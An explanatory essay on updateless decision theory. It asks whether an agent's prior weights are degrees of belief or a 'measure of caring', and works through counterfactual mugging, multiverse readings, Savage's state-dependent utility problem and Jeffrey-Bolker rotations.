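# Probability as a measure of caring in updateless decision theory

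## Priors, updating and choosing a policy in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what situation it is in. The usual method requires a weight for each way the world might be and a measure of how good the agent considers it. When the agent learns something, it revises the weights, and most people interpret the revised weights as the agent's beliefs. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai set out in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong, omits this revision. An updateless agent uses its original weights to choose a single plan covering every situation it might meet, then follows that plan whatever it observes.

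Beliefs ought to change when the evidence does, so it is unclear what the weights mean for an agent that never updates them. Dai leaned towards the view that they measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world.

### Worlds, weights and conditioning

In this literature, a world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. An agent's prior gives each world w a weight, written m(w), before the agent has observed anything. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A utility function gives each world a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's weight times the utility it would have if the agent chose that option. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the textbook rule, which is to take the available action with the highest expected utility.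 Most of the paper addresses a problem that this rule hides, which is how to say what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not in fact take.

An agent learns by applying Bayes' rule, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis h, given evidence e, to P(e|h) · P(h) / P(e). The rule is much simpler when the hypotheses are complete worlds, because P(e|h) is then 1 if the world contains the observation and 0 if it contradicts it. The agent sets the weights of the contradicted worlds to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1, which is called conditioning.

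An urn holds two red balls and one white, and somebody draws all three in turn without looking. The three possible worlds are red-red-white, red-white-red and white-red-red. A sensible prior gives each a weight of 1/3, and the second ball is red in two of them, so the probability of a red second ball is 2/3. If the first ball comes out red, the agent rules out white-red-red, and the weight of each remaining world rises to 1/2. The second ball is red in only one of these, so the probability of a red second ball falls to 1/2. On the ordinary reading, these new numbers are credences, or degrees of belief about which world is actual.

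### The updateless rule

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions therefore has four policies to compare. The updateless rule tells it to choose the policy p for which the sum

Σ m(w) · U(w, p)

is largest. The sum runs over all worlds, and U(w, p) is the utility of world w if the agent follows p. Having found the best policy, the agent looks up what it prescribes for the observation at hand and does that. At no stage does it set any m(w) to zero or rescale the rest.

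The policy p can affect U through more than the agent's own actions. If someone else predicts the agent, what p prescribes in one situation can change what that person does in another. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) allows for this by treating worlds as computer programs, some of which call the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. The procedure returns the same output everywhere it runs with a given input, and so does anything logically equivalent to it.

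The formula above corresponds to Dai's second version of the theory, UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In UDT1, the agent waits for an input and then looks for the best output for that input. In UDT1.1, it computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, then applies the best one. Both versions contain a function for the agent's fallible judgement about how the programs would run. The formula omits this function and assumes the agent can work out U(w, p).

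For most decisions the rule agrees with conditioning. Go back to the urn and suppose that the agent, having seen a red first ball, must state a probability q that the second is red. It scores log q if the ball is red and log(1 − q) if it is white. The part of the prior sum that depends on q is

1/3 · log q + 1/3 · log(1 − q),

and this peaks at q = 1/2, the same answer as before. The world white-red-red still has its full third of the weight, but q makes no difference there, because in that world the agent never sees a red first ball. Conditioning would have multiplied both terms by 3/2 and left the peak where it was. Dai puts a larger urn, with five red balls and five white, through the same procedure. The best prediction at each draw is again the share of red among the balls that remain, for instance 4/9 after one red.

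Soares and Fallenstein observe that conditioning is usually the best policy. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions, but not vice versa. The two approaches differ when what the agent does after one observation affects a world in which it observes something else.

### Counterfactual mugging

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov published the standard case of this kind, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on 19 March 2009, and Dai posted his theory on 13 August, not yet under the name "updateless decision theory". In Nesov's case, an honest and reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and will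 never meet Omega again.

There are two worlds and one decision, how to respond to the request for money, so the policies are paying if asked and refusing if asked.

| World | Prior weight | Weight after conditioning on tails | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | +10,000 | 0 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1 | −100 | 0 |

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 1/2 · 10,000 − 1/2 · 100 = 4,950 dollars. After conditioning on tails, its expected value is 0 · 10,000 − 1 · 100 = −100 dollars. Refusing is worth nothing in either case, so the updateless agent pays and an agent that conditions first refuses.

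Dai writes the same case as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped and a starting balance of 100 dollars. Paying then gives an expected balance of 5,050 dollars and refusing gives 100, so the gap is again 4,950. Paying can still be better if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r). Paying is better when r exceeds 0.505, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss.

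Nesov rules out the easy justifications for paying. Someone who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if they refused to pay, but this agent learned of it too late. The game is also not repeated, so the agent can't gain money over many rounds by making a habit of paying. Repetition matters to people's intuitions. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular feature of the environment and often asks such things.

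The two most common theories of rational choice both refuse to pay. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that the action was taken, but both start from weights already conditioned on tails. As LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory notes, either would have agreed to the deal if asked before the toss. Choosing between policies instead of actions is not enough to change the result. An agent that compares "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked" using a weight of 0 on heads and 1 on tails gets −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it refuses, whereas it would pay if it kept the half weight on heads. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives this as the main reason for preferring the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

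*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game with two people who reason well instead of an outlandish predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, and Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by giving his honest estimate. Alice plays only once and draws Low.

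If Alice draws a Low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she would hide either card, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be High, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws High. Before the draw, that policy has an expected loss of 50 cents, against 25 cents for always hiding. An updateless Alice therefore hides a Low card, accepting a 25-cent loss that she could avoid by showing it, because the policy of always hiding reduces her loss when she draws High.

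Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the theory makes sense only if the agent picks its policy from a standpoint that already covers every situation that could arise. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and will sometimes think of possibilities its prior left out.

### Half the weight on a coin that fell tails

The agent that pays Omega knows that the coin fell tails, and its other choices show this. Suppose that, after the toss, it is offered a ticket that costs 99 cents and pays a dollar on tails. Buying the ticket on seeing tails gains a cent in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world, so the prior-weighted sum rises by half a cent and the agent buys. It would buy at any price below a dollar, as would someone certain of tails. Yet when Omega asks for money, the agent gives a dollar in the heads world the same weight as a dollar in the tails world.

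No single current credence in heads explains both choices. Only a credence of zero explains the ticket choice at every price, but explaining the payment requires a credence above 1/101, because only then does 10,000 dollars on heads outweigh 100 dollars on tails.

A defender of the belief reading can answer that one half was the right credence before the toss, and that the agent is carrying out the plan it would have made then. This answer is fairly natural for a coin, though it leaves open why a belief the agent has since given up should still guide its actions. It is harder to apply to the prior as a whole, which is supposed to come before every observation and which no actual agent was ever in a position to believe.

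The question changes if the other worlds also exist. Two proposals, one from physics and one closer to metaphysics, have shaped the discussion because in both, multiple worlds exist side by side.

The first is the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957. Quantum theory describes the state before a measurement as a combination of the possible outcomes, each with a number called its amplitude. In the textbook account, the measurement picks one outcome at random, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In the many-worlds reading, every outcome occurs in its own branch, and each branch contains a successor of the experimenter who sees that outcome. The squared magnitudes, or Born weights, still sum to 1. But an experimenter who faces branches with weights 0.9 and 0.1 knows that both results will happen, so it is no longer obvious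 what the 0.9 is a probability of.

Max Tegmark, a physicist, goes much further and proposes that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He calls this Level IV, the widest of his four kinds of multiverse. Our universe would be one of these structures, others would have quite different laws, and none would be the only real one. Dai suggests taking Level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule it out and because people may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, whether or not those structures exist physically.

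Quantum branches alone do not resolve Nesov's puzzle. In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and falls the same way in the overwhelming share of branches. Omega therefore pays out in almost no branches, but the calculation in favour of paying is unchanged. In Tegmark's multiverse, a world where the coin fell heads does exist, as a different structure. An agent that believed it lived in this multiverse would still have no use for a weight representing how likely such a world was to exist, since all such worlds exist.

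Dai's founding post introduced the weights as part of what the agent wants. Dai wrote that if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent those preferences. Later that year, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he asked what such weights are, and considered beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which world one is in, degrees of reality and degrees of caring. The question remains open on the forum where he raised it. *What does "probability" really mean?* (2022) reports that many people there seem to prefer the "measure of caring", though its author has reservations.

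The belief reading also faces an objection based on what an agent is. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, by the forum contributor cousin_it (2010), described the theory as a fixed set of weights on universes. When a commenter asked whether these were just probabilities by another name, cousin_it replied, "If the weights are probabilities, then what are they probabilities of?" A routine that sorts the list 1, 3, 2 runs in every universe where something calls it with that list, and there is no fact about which one it is "in". If an agent is also a computation, the same is true of the agent.

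## Four readings of a prior weight

The year before, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai had considered four answers to cousin_it's question. The answers differ on which worlds exist and what a world's weight measures.

| Reading | Which worlds are real | What a world's weight measures |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-world | Only one | How strongly the agent believes that this world is the real one |
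| Location | All of them | How strongly the agent believes that it is in this world |
| Reality-fluid | Some more than others | How real the world is |
| Caring | All of them | How much the agent cares about what happens there |

Dai considers the actual-world reading mainstream and used it without comment in his previous post. *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, an earlier post on the same forum, describes the usual version, in which probabilities are degrees of uncertainty in someone's mind. Dai has three objections. It seems arbitrary that one possible world should be real and the others not. Most possible worlds contain no life, so if only one is real, we are very lucky to be here. We know nothing about the process that determines which world is real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights.

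On the location reading there is no luck to explain, because every world is real, including the ones with life in them. But an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another. This is an argument for equal weights, which are impossible if there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose there is one world for each whole number. The weights must sum to 1, but the sum is infinite if every world gets the same positive weight, and zero if every world gets zero.

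Several commenters tried to defend equal weights. One proposed counting worlds at the finest level of detail, so that a coin is biased towards heads if more arrangements of molecules lead to heads than to tails. This works only if the number of arrangements is finite, and Dai answered that nobody can be sure of that even now, let alone before observing anything. Another suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, as calculus allows, but "evenly" depends on how the worlds are labelled. If they are labelled with the numbers x between 0 and 1 and the weight is spread evenly, half of it lies below 1/2. If each world is then relabelled x², the worlds and their weights stay the same, but half the weight lies on labels below 1/4, so it is no longer spread evenly.

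The reality-fluid reading treats a world's weight as the amount of "reality fluid" it has. This is the forum's half-joking name for a supposed objective quantity that some existing worlds have more of than others. Dai finds it arbitrary which worlds should have more. An agent that has observed nothing also knows no more about which worlds have more than about which world is the real one.

The remaining reading is that a prior weight measures how much an agent cares about a world. Which worlds an agent cares about also seems arbitrary, but Dai thinks this is perhaps less of a problem, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also describes this reading less favorably, as adding one more hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved.

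The four readings differ on what would make a weight wrong. One commenter suspected that they were a single reading, with the word "real" variously meaning "in my world", "possible", "likely" and "important to me". The word's meaning does shift in these discussions, but Dai answered a similar doubt by saying that the readings lead people to look for the right prior in different places.

### What the caring measure is

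A caring measure m has the same form as any other prior, and an updateless agent uses it in the same weighted sum to rank policies. The measure is defined by the trade-offs the agent will accept. The agent will give up one unit of utility in world w to gain more than m(w)/m(v) units in world v. If m(w) is 0.6 and m(v) is 0.2, it must gain more than three units in v for each unit it loses in w. The definition assumes that a unit of utility is the same size in every world and that the value of a world depends only on what happens inside it.

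In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) describes taking an umbrella as helping the versions of himself who live in worlds where it will rain and inconveniencing those who live in dry ones. For example, the day in the rainy world might be worth 7 with an umbrella and 1 without, and the day in the dry world 8 with an umbrella and 10 without. The umbrella gains 6 in the rainy world and loses 2 in the dry one, so the agent takes it if m(rain) is above 1/4. Somebody who reads m as belief does the same arithmetic and takes the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 1/4.

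The weight is separate from the utility. This agent prefers dry days whether or not it has an umbrella, and raising m(rain) doesn't make it like rain more. It only makes the agent more willing to carry an umbrella on dry days in order to have one on wet days. A commenter under Dai's post confused the two when he objected that someone who cares about living until tomorrow does not assign death a probability of zero, since anyone who did would step in front of buses. Caring about living until tomorrow is part of the agent's utility, and given that utility, a large weight on the worlds where a bus is coming makes the agent more careful when crossing the road.

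A credence is a judgement about what is true, and can be accurate or inaccurate. An agent can have a credence of 1 that the rainy and dry worlds both exist, and still give them caring weights of 0.3 and 0.7. An objective chance belongs to a physical process inside a world, and doesn't depend on what anybody believes or wants. For example, an atom might have an even chance of decaying within the hour. Another commenter used blackjack to show that people often want a probability where no such chance remains. The top card of the deck is already fixed, but a player who hasn't seen it still has to decide whether to ask for it.

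Reality fluid is the easiest of these to confuse with caring, because the numbers could be identical. But reality fluid, if it exists, is the same for everyone, so two agents who disagree about it can't both be right, whereas two agents with different caring measures need not disagree about any fact. Scott Garrabrant said in the comments on Benya (2014), *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, that if somebody proved that an objective measure existed, he would adopt it in place of his own and would not multiply the two together. Multiplying would count the same consideration twice, so a world with a quarter of another's weight would count for only a sixteenth as much.

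Garrabrant also thought he would choose somewhat differently if only one world existed, picked at random using the same weights, and he attributed this to risk aversion. Suppose a policy goes badly in a tenth of the worlds, by weight. Someone who dislikes gambles may feel differently about a 10% chance that the only real world goes badly than about the certainty that a tenth of what exists does.

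The definition covers only prior weights. In the comments on Dai's post, someone asked what a probability of one half for heads would mean. Another commenter answered that you care equally about your selves who see heads and your selves who see tails. The questioner then imagined an altruist who keeps caring about the heads worlds after seeing tails. She would surely give tails a probability of about 1, but that probability can't measure her caring, because her caring has not changed.

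### The argument from arbitrariness

Dai considers arbitrariness the main problem with all four readings. He prefers the caring reading mostly because he thinks arbitrariness is less of a problem for it. His argument has three premises.

1. A prior comes before every observation, so it ought to express total ignorance.
2. Any definite prior contains some information, which anyone could infer by looking at it.
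3. Unexplained information is a defect in a belief or in a distribution of reality, but an agent may have arbitrary values.

If all three are true, a definite prior is least objectionable when it expresses what the agent cares about. The conclusion is only comparative, and Dai says just that he leans towards it.

His example for the second premise is a prior that looks as neutral as possible. It comes from feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treating the output as the history of a world. A world that needs a program of n bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But there are many universal machines, and a world that needs only a short program on one may need a long program on another. The weights therefore depend on which machine somebody chose, and an agent that had observed nothing would have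 had no grounds for the choice.

The information might come from evolution, which has presumably built some useful expectations into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust these expectations only to the extent that evolution works like learning from evidence. In that case, our inborn expectations come from updating an earlier prior, and we still have to ask where the information in that prior came from.

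Matolcsi gives an extreme example of how the weights can depend on the choice of machine. Some contrived machine has Bigfoot standing in the next room built into its programming language, so a world with Bigfoot there has a very short program on that machine. Defenders of the method point out that changing machines alters the weights by no more than a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. But Matolcsi has to use the evidence he has now to decide whether to go next door, and the factor can be enormous. If one machine needs a 100-bit program to imitate another, their weights for the same world can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

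Dai himself argued for convergence in 2014, in the comments on Benya's post. He thought this prior was originally attractive because it is close enough to any computable prior, including the right one if that is computable, for their predictions to converge after enough observations, and not because it is itself the right one. Convergence helps an updateless agent less than an agent that conditions. In Nesov's game, whether to pay depends on the ratio between the prior weights of heads and tails, and no observation changes that ratio. If the choice of machine affected it, the effect is permanent.

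The second premise seems safe where there are infinitely many worlds. Garrabrant wanted to value all worlds equally but found that "uniform distribution" meant nothing for an infinite collection, so he picked the simplicity-based measure that felt closest to it. *PSA* (2026), a forum post on how to weigh all possible realities, proposes doing without a measure and adding everything up in a number system where infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But its author admits that such sums depend on the order of the terms, so somebody still has to choose an order. The premise is weaker for a finite list of worlds, since each of six worlds can get a weight of one sixth. Even then, an agent needs some information to know that there are no others.

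The first premise is easier to resist. *Probability is Subjectively Objective* describes subjective Bayesians as using probability theory to keep uncertain beliefs logically coherent. Coherence does not require a prior to express ignorance. Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in a discussion of his post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, told Dai that he holds the actual-world view and does not find its arbitrariness a problem. He said that why the world is the way it is remains a mystery, but that our confusion about it is not evidence that other worlds exist.

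This is a good answer to the complaint that it is arbitrary which world is real, but it does not help with choosing the weights. To choose them, DiGiovanni relies on basic epistemic principles, such as dividing credence equally among possibilities one can't tell apart, other things being equal. With infinitely many worlds he would need something more, and would have to accept it without deriving it from anything else. People who keep the belief reading can accept that, but they must still explain to Matolcsi why a 50 per cent credence in Bigfoot next door is worse than an odd taste in ice cream. Anyone who holds the caring reading must explain this too, perhaps more urgently, because on that reading a prior is a kind of taste.

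The third premise depends on the claim that people may value whatever they like, which Dai never fully believed. In a comment under his own post, he argued that preferences are not completely arbitrary. Moral philosophers have arguments about what we should want, even if these are much weaker than arguments about rational belief, and hearing them can change what people want. On the caring reading, he said, choosing the initial weights becomes a job for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is.

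If so, the question of which prior is right becomes the question of how one ought to divide one's care, which may be just as hard. But different considerations count. If people in complicated worlds matter as much as people in simple ones, that is a reason to give complicated worlds more care, but it is not evidence that the actual world is complicated. By 2014 Dai's guess was that progress would first require a better understanding of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Someone who thinks there are objective facts about what matters will find arbitrary caring as troubling as arbitrary belief.

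Another worry is that the caring reading tolerates too much. In the comments on Benya's post, a forum member called kokotajlod imagined believing that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a big enough universe, infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot, and he could defend his belief by saying that he cares most about those copies. Garrabrant conceded that this was not objectively different from his own preference for simple worlds, but from his perspective simple worlds really were more important, just as killing really was bad. To kokotajlod, this counted against the theory, because the same move could make almost any set of beliefs fit ordinary behaviour. He seems right about that, so fitting ordinary behaviour does not favour the caring reading, though this does not tell us which of the other readings to prefer.

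### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who calls probability a measure of caring might mean only that one *can* read the weights this way. This claim is hard to dispute because, as Dai notes, the weights affect decisions by multiplying utilities, and the product is the same whatever we call its factors. But the claim is true of any agent that maximises expected utility, including one that conditions on everything it sees, so it gives no reason to abandon the belief reading.

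A stronger claim is that caring is the *best* reading of an updateless agent's weights. Such an agent keeps giving weight to worlds that its observations contradict, which is normal if the weights measure concern but odd if they measure belief. Dai leaned towards this view in 2009. He thought the caring reading fitted well with the idea that conditioning is only an approximation to the updateless rule, and he also had the argument from arbitrariness, which did not depend on puzzles like Nesov's. Five years later he was less committed, and discussed how to distribute care "assuming the 'caring' interpretation is the right approach in the first place".

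The boldest claim is that probability can only be a measure of caring. Garrabrant came close to it in 2014. He believed that Tegmark's multiverse has no objective measure, so its only weights are the ones agents supply. He also said that he was still confused about much of this, and was surprised that about a hundred comments had produced no serious rebuttal. Establishing the claim would require ruling out the other three readings, and the argument from arbitrariness at most makes them less attractive. One commenter explained the caring reading by saying that probability is part of decision theory and not of reality. That is not enough to establish the claim either, because credences are also not part of the world outside the agent.

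In the same thread, Nesov argued instead that an agent has only its own map of what might happen to use in deciding, and that the weights belong to events on that map. They are subjective because different agents have different maps, and objective because they govern how the agent with that map ought to reason. This version of the caring reading does not require the other worlds to exist.

Matolcsi thinks the bets a person would make are all there is to say about that person's probabilities. He even treats anticipating an event as betting time on thinking about its consequences. But he can't find a stake that gives sensible odds on every question. Ten dollars is worth very little during hyperinflation, so money is a poor way to measure how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is. A happy planet appearing far away is a better stake, but it stops working when the question is whether we live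 in a simulation, because one then has to ask whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He therefore keeps probabilities for things like rain and inflation. For the stranger questions, he drops them and asks which action leads to a better world by his values, whereas Garrabrant keeps the weights and calls them caring.

*PSA* lists Dai, Garrabrant and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as proponents of a caring measure, and Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as proponents of an objective one. It calls the caring measure "a bit unmotivated", because our probabilities, or existence itself, should not depend entirely on what we prefer. This is an objection to the boldest claim, since the weaker claim that the weights can be read as caring does not make anything's existence depend on preferences.

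DiGiovanni rejects the caring reading. He says that when he forms beliefs about the world, he does not seem to be asking how much he cares about different possible worlds. He also rejects updatelessness, unless the agent has had the chance to commit in advance. In his view, once the coin has landed, the world where it landed the other way doesn't exist, and he sees no reason to act as though it still had half the weight. He revises his weights when he learns something, as one does with beliefs, so Dai's argument from updatelessness gives him no reason to call them anything else.

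## Why choices alone cannot separate probability from utility

An agent's choices reveal neither the weights it gives to different worlds nor whether those weights are beliefs or degrees of caring. The updateless rule multiplies each world's weight by its utility, and only the products determine which policy is best.

### Moving weight into utility

Take any function f that gives each world a positive number. Multiply every weight m(w) by f(w), divide by a constant Z so that the new weights sum to 1, and divide every utility in w by f(w). A policy p now has the total

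Σ [m(w) · f(w) / Z] · [U(w, p) / f(w)] = (1/Z) · Σ m(w) · U(w, p).

The two factors of f(w) cancel, which leaves the old total divided by Z. Since Z is positive and the same for every policy, the ranking of policies does not change. With infinitely many worlds, the only restriction on f is that Z must be finite.

Suppose Anna thinks a coin is 90 per cent likely to land heads, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Ben thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads, perhaps because heads would leave him short of money. Each considers a bet that wins a dollar on heads and loses five on tails. Anna values it at 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4, and Ben at 0.5 · 9 · 1 − 0.5 · 1 · 5 = 2. Ben's figure is five times Anna's for this and every other small bet on the coin, so they accept and refuse the same ones.

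Clara believes that both outcomes happen, in separate worlds, and gives nine tenths of her care to the world where the coin lands heads. She does the same calculation as Anna. An observer with a complete record of their bets could not tell the three people apart.

New evidence does not help the observer tell Anna and Ben apart. Suppose a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time reports tails. Anna multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 and 0.1 by 0.8, which gives odds of 0.18 to 0.08, or 9 to 4, in favour of heads. Ben now thinks tails is four times as likely as heads. But he still cares nine times as much about heads, so a dollar on heads is worth 9/4 as much to him as a dollar on tails, and he goes on betting exactly as Anna does.

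### Savage's assumption about prizes

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theory of how to infer probabilities from choices. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns a prize to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. He also proved that only one set of probabilities fits those preferences, provided each prize has the same utility in every state.

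We infer a person's probabilities from which outcomes she would rather win a prize on. Someone who would rather win 100 dollars on heads than on tails must think heads more likely, provided that 100 dollars is worth the same to her in both cases. Ben thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but he would also rather win on heads because the money is worth more to him in that case.

Ben satisfies the two of Savage's axioms that seem to exclude people like him. The first requires that a person who prefers one prize to another prefer it in every state she considers possible, and Ben always prefers more money to less. The second requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on, and Ben always prefers to bet on heads. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses the rescaling above to generalize the point. The axioms restrict preferences,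 which rescaling does not change, so rescaling cannot violate them. If a person gives every state a positive probability, then any other set of positive probabilities, including equal ones, will fit her choices equally well once her utilities are rescaled to match.

Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, and no choice can confirm that assumption. In the working paper *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni concludes that whether these probabilities represent the person's beliefs is "untestable".

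In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that Savage's probability is unique only relative to an assumption about which prizes have a constant value, and that different assumptions can give the same person different probabilities. Their example, which Baccelli retells, involves two currencies. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in A and one that pays a dollar in B, so if dollars have a constant value, she thinks the states are equally likely. But she is also indifferent between a ticket that pays two euros in A and one that pays one euro in B, because each payment is worth two dollars. If euros have a constant value, she thinks B is twice as likely as A, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's axioms,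 and many more fit if neither currency has to have a constant value.

Matolcsi's trouble with betting ten dollars on hyperinflation was an example of the same problem. It is even harder to find something that is plainly worth the same in all possible worlds, because they may have different laws of nature and different inhabitants.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory without Savage's prizes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind it. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own actions, by how good it would be to learn that they were true. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by probability. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

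V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) states the matching condition on preferences, that if A is better than B, "A or B" must fall between them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs.

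Jeffrey need not assume that prizes have the same value in every state. But his theory does not generally give unique probabilities, even when all its axioms hold, whereas Savage's does once utilities are held constant across states.

Nesov's post *Bayesian utility* (2009) shows how this happens. Multiplying a proposition's probability by its value gives a second measure, Q(A) = P(A) · V(A), which Nesov calls "shouldness". With finitely many possibilities, one can choose the scale of value so that all values are positive and Q sums to 1, like P. The value of A is then Q(A)/P(A), so the two measures together determine the agent's whole ranking. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms also guarantee a ratio of two measures.

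The measures P and Q can be mixed without changing the ranking of propositions. Suppose the average of P and Q replaces P, while Q stays the same. A proposition whose old value was V now has the value 2V/(1 + V), which rises whenever V rises, so the ranking stays the same. Good propositions become more probable but less valuable. For example, one with a probability of 0.1 and a value of 2 now has a probability of 0.15 and a value of 4/3.

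Demski (2018), in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, explains the same freedom with a picture he credits to Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow that runs P units right and Q units up, or down if Q is negative. The arrow's slope is the proposition's value, and adding the arrows of two incompatible propositions A and B gives the arrow for "A or B". Rotating all the arrows through the same angle changes both the probabilities and the values, but the slopes stay in the same order provided that no arrow passes the vertical. Demski calls this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

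In his example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp. The traveller starts by giving all four combinations the same probability. A rotation of 30 degrees replaces P with P · cos 30° − Q · sin 30° and Q with P · sin 30° + Q · cos 30°. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the following numbers.

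| Path and world | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | +1 | 0.11 | +3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.18 | +1.51 |

The rotation changes the value of going left from 0.25 to 0.97 and that of going right from −0.25 to 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But going left is now evidence of being in Right World, with a probability of about 75 per cent. When a commenter asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact, Demski agreed that it was weird but said that it followed from the axioms. He considered axioms like Savage's, which make such rotations impossible, "cheating".

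Another commenter compared the rotation to a practice in finance. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.2 and a boom 0.8, and a dollar is worth twice as much to people in a recession as in a boom. The prices of contracts that pay out in a recession or a boom will reflect probability multiplied by the relative value of a dollar, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become "risk-neutral" probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Traders routinely reason with these numbers as if they were ordinary probabilities, although the 1/3 partly measures how badly people will need the money.

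The preferences of Jeffrey's agent still limit what its probabilities can be. Suppose that it prefers a to b and b to c, but would rather learn "b or c" than "a or c". Nesov points out that no utilities can produce this ranking if a, b and c are equally likely. It is easy to produce if a is improbable. For example, if a, b and c have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and values of 3, 2 and 0, then "a or c" is worth 0.75 and "b or c" is worth 1.33. If the agent considers some propositions arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, the arrows cannot be rotated, and the probabilities are unique.

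These limits help less with an updateless agent, which compares policies and need not rank every proposition as a piece of news. Its weights can be rescaled by any positive f. No one could observe even a full ranking of its policies because, as Nesov remarks in the comments, an agent that can pick the best policy has no need to rank the others.

### What follows for the two readings

Clara and Anna make all the same choices, so choices cannot show whether the caring reading or the belief reading is correct. Nesov concluded that nothing about P is "inherently epistemic" and that a prior is "half of preference", but his mathematics gives no more reason to call P a measure of caring than a measure of belief. A sceptical commenter under Demski's post observed that if we start from a ranking and split it into a ratio, the denominator is a probability only because we called it one. He thought that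 a caring measure, too, should appear before the calculation and not as a label for one of its results.

Rescaling also makes the caring measure ambiguous. If Ben believed, like Clara, that both outcomes happen, he could describe the same choices using caring weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with ordinary utilities, or weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with utilities nine times as large on heads. The definition of a caring measure avoids this ambiguity only by treating a unit of utility as the same size in every world, a version of Savage's assumption.

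People who think that weights and utilities both measure caring may not mind that choices reveal only their product. For them, the product is how much an outcome in a given world matters to the agent, and how they divide it is a convention. But then they cannot ask whether simple worlds deserve more weight until something fixes the units of utility in each world, such as a requirement of efficiency across worlds. The division matters more if the weights are beliefs, because only the weights are then supposed to fit the facts.

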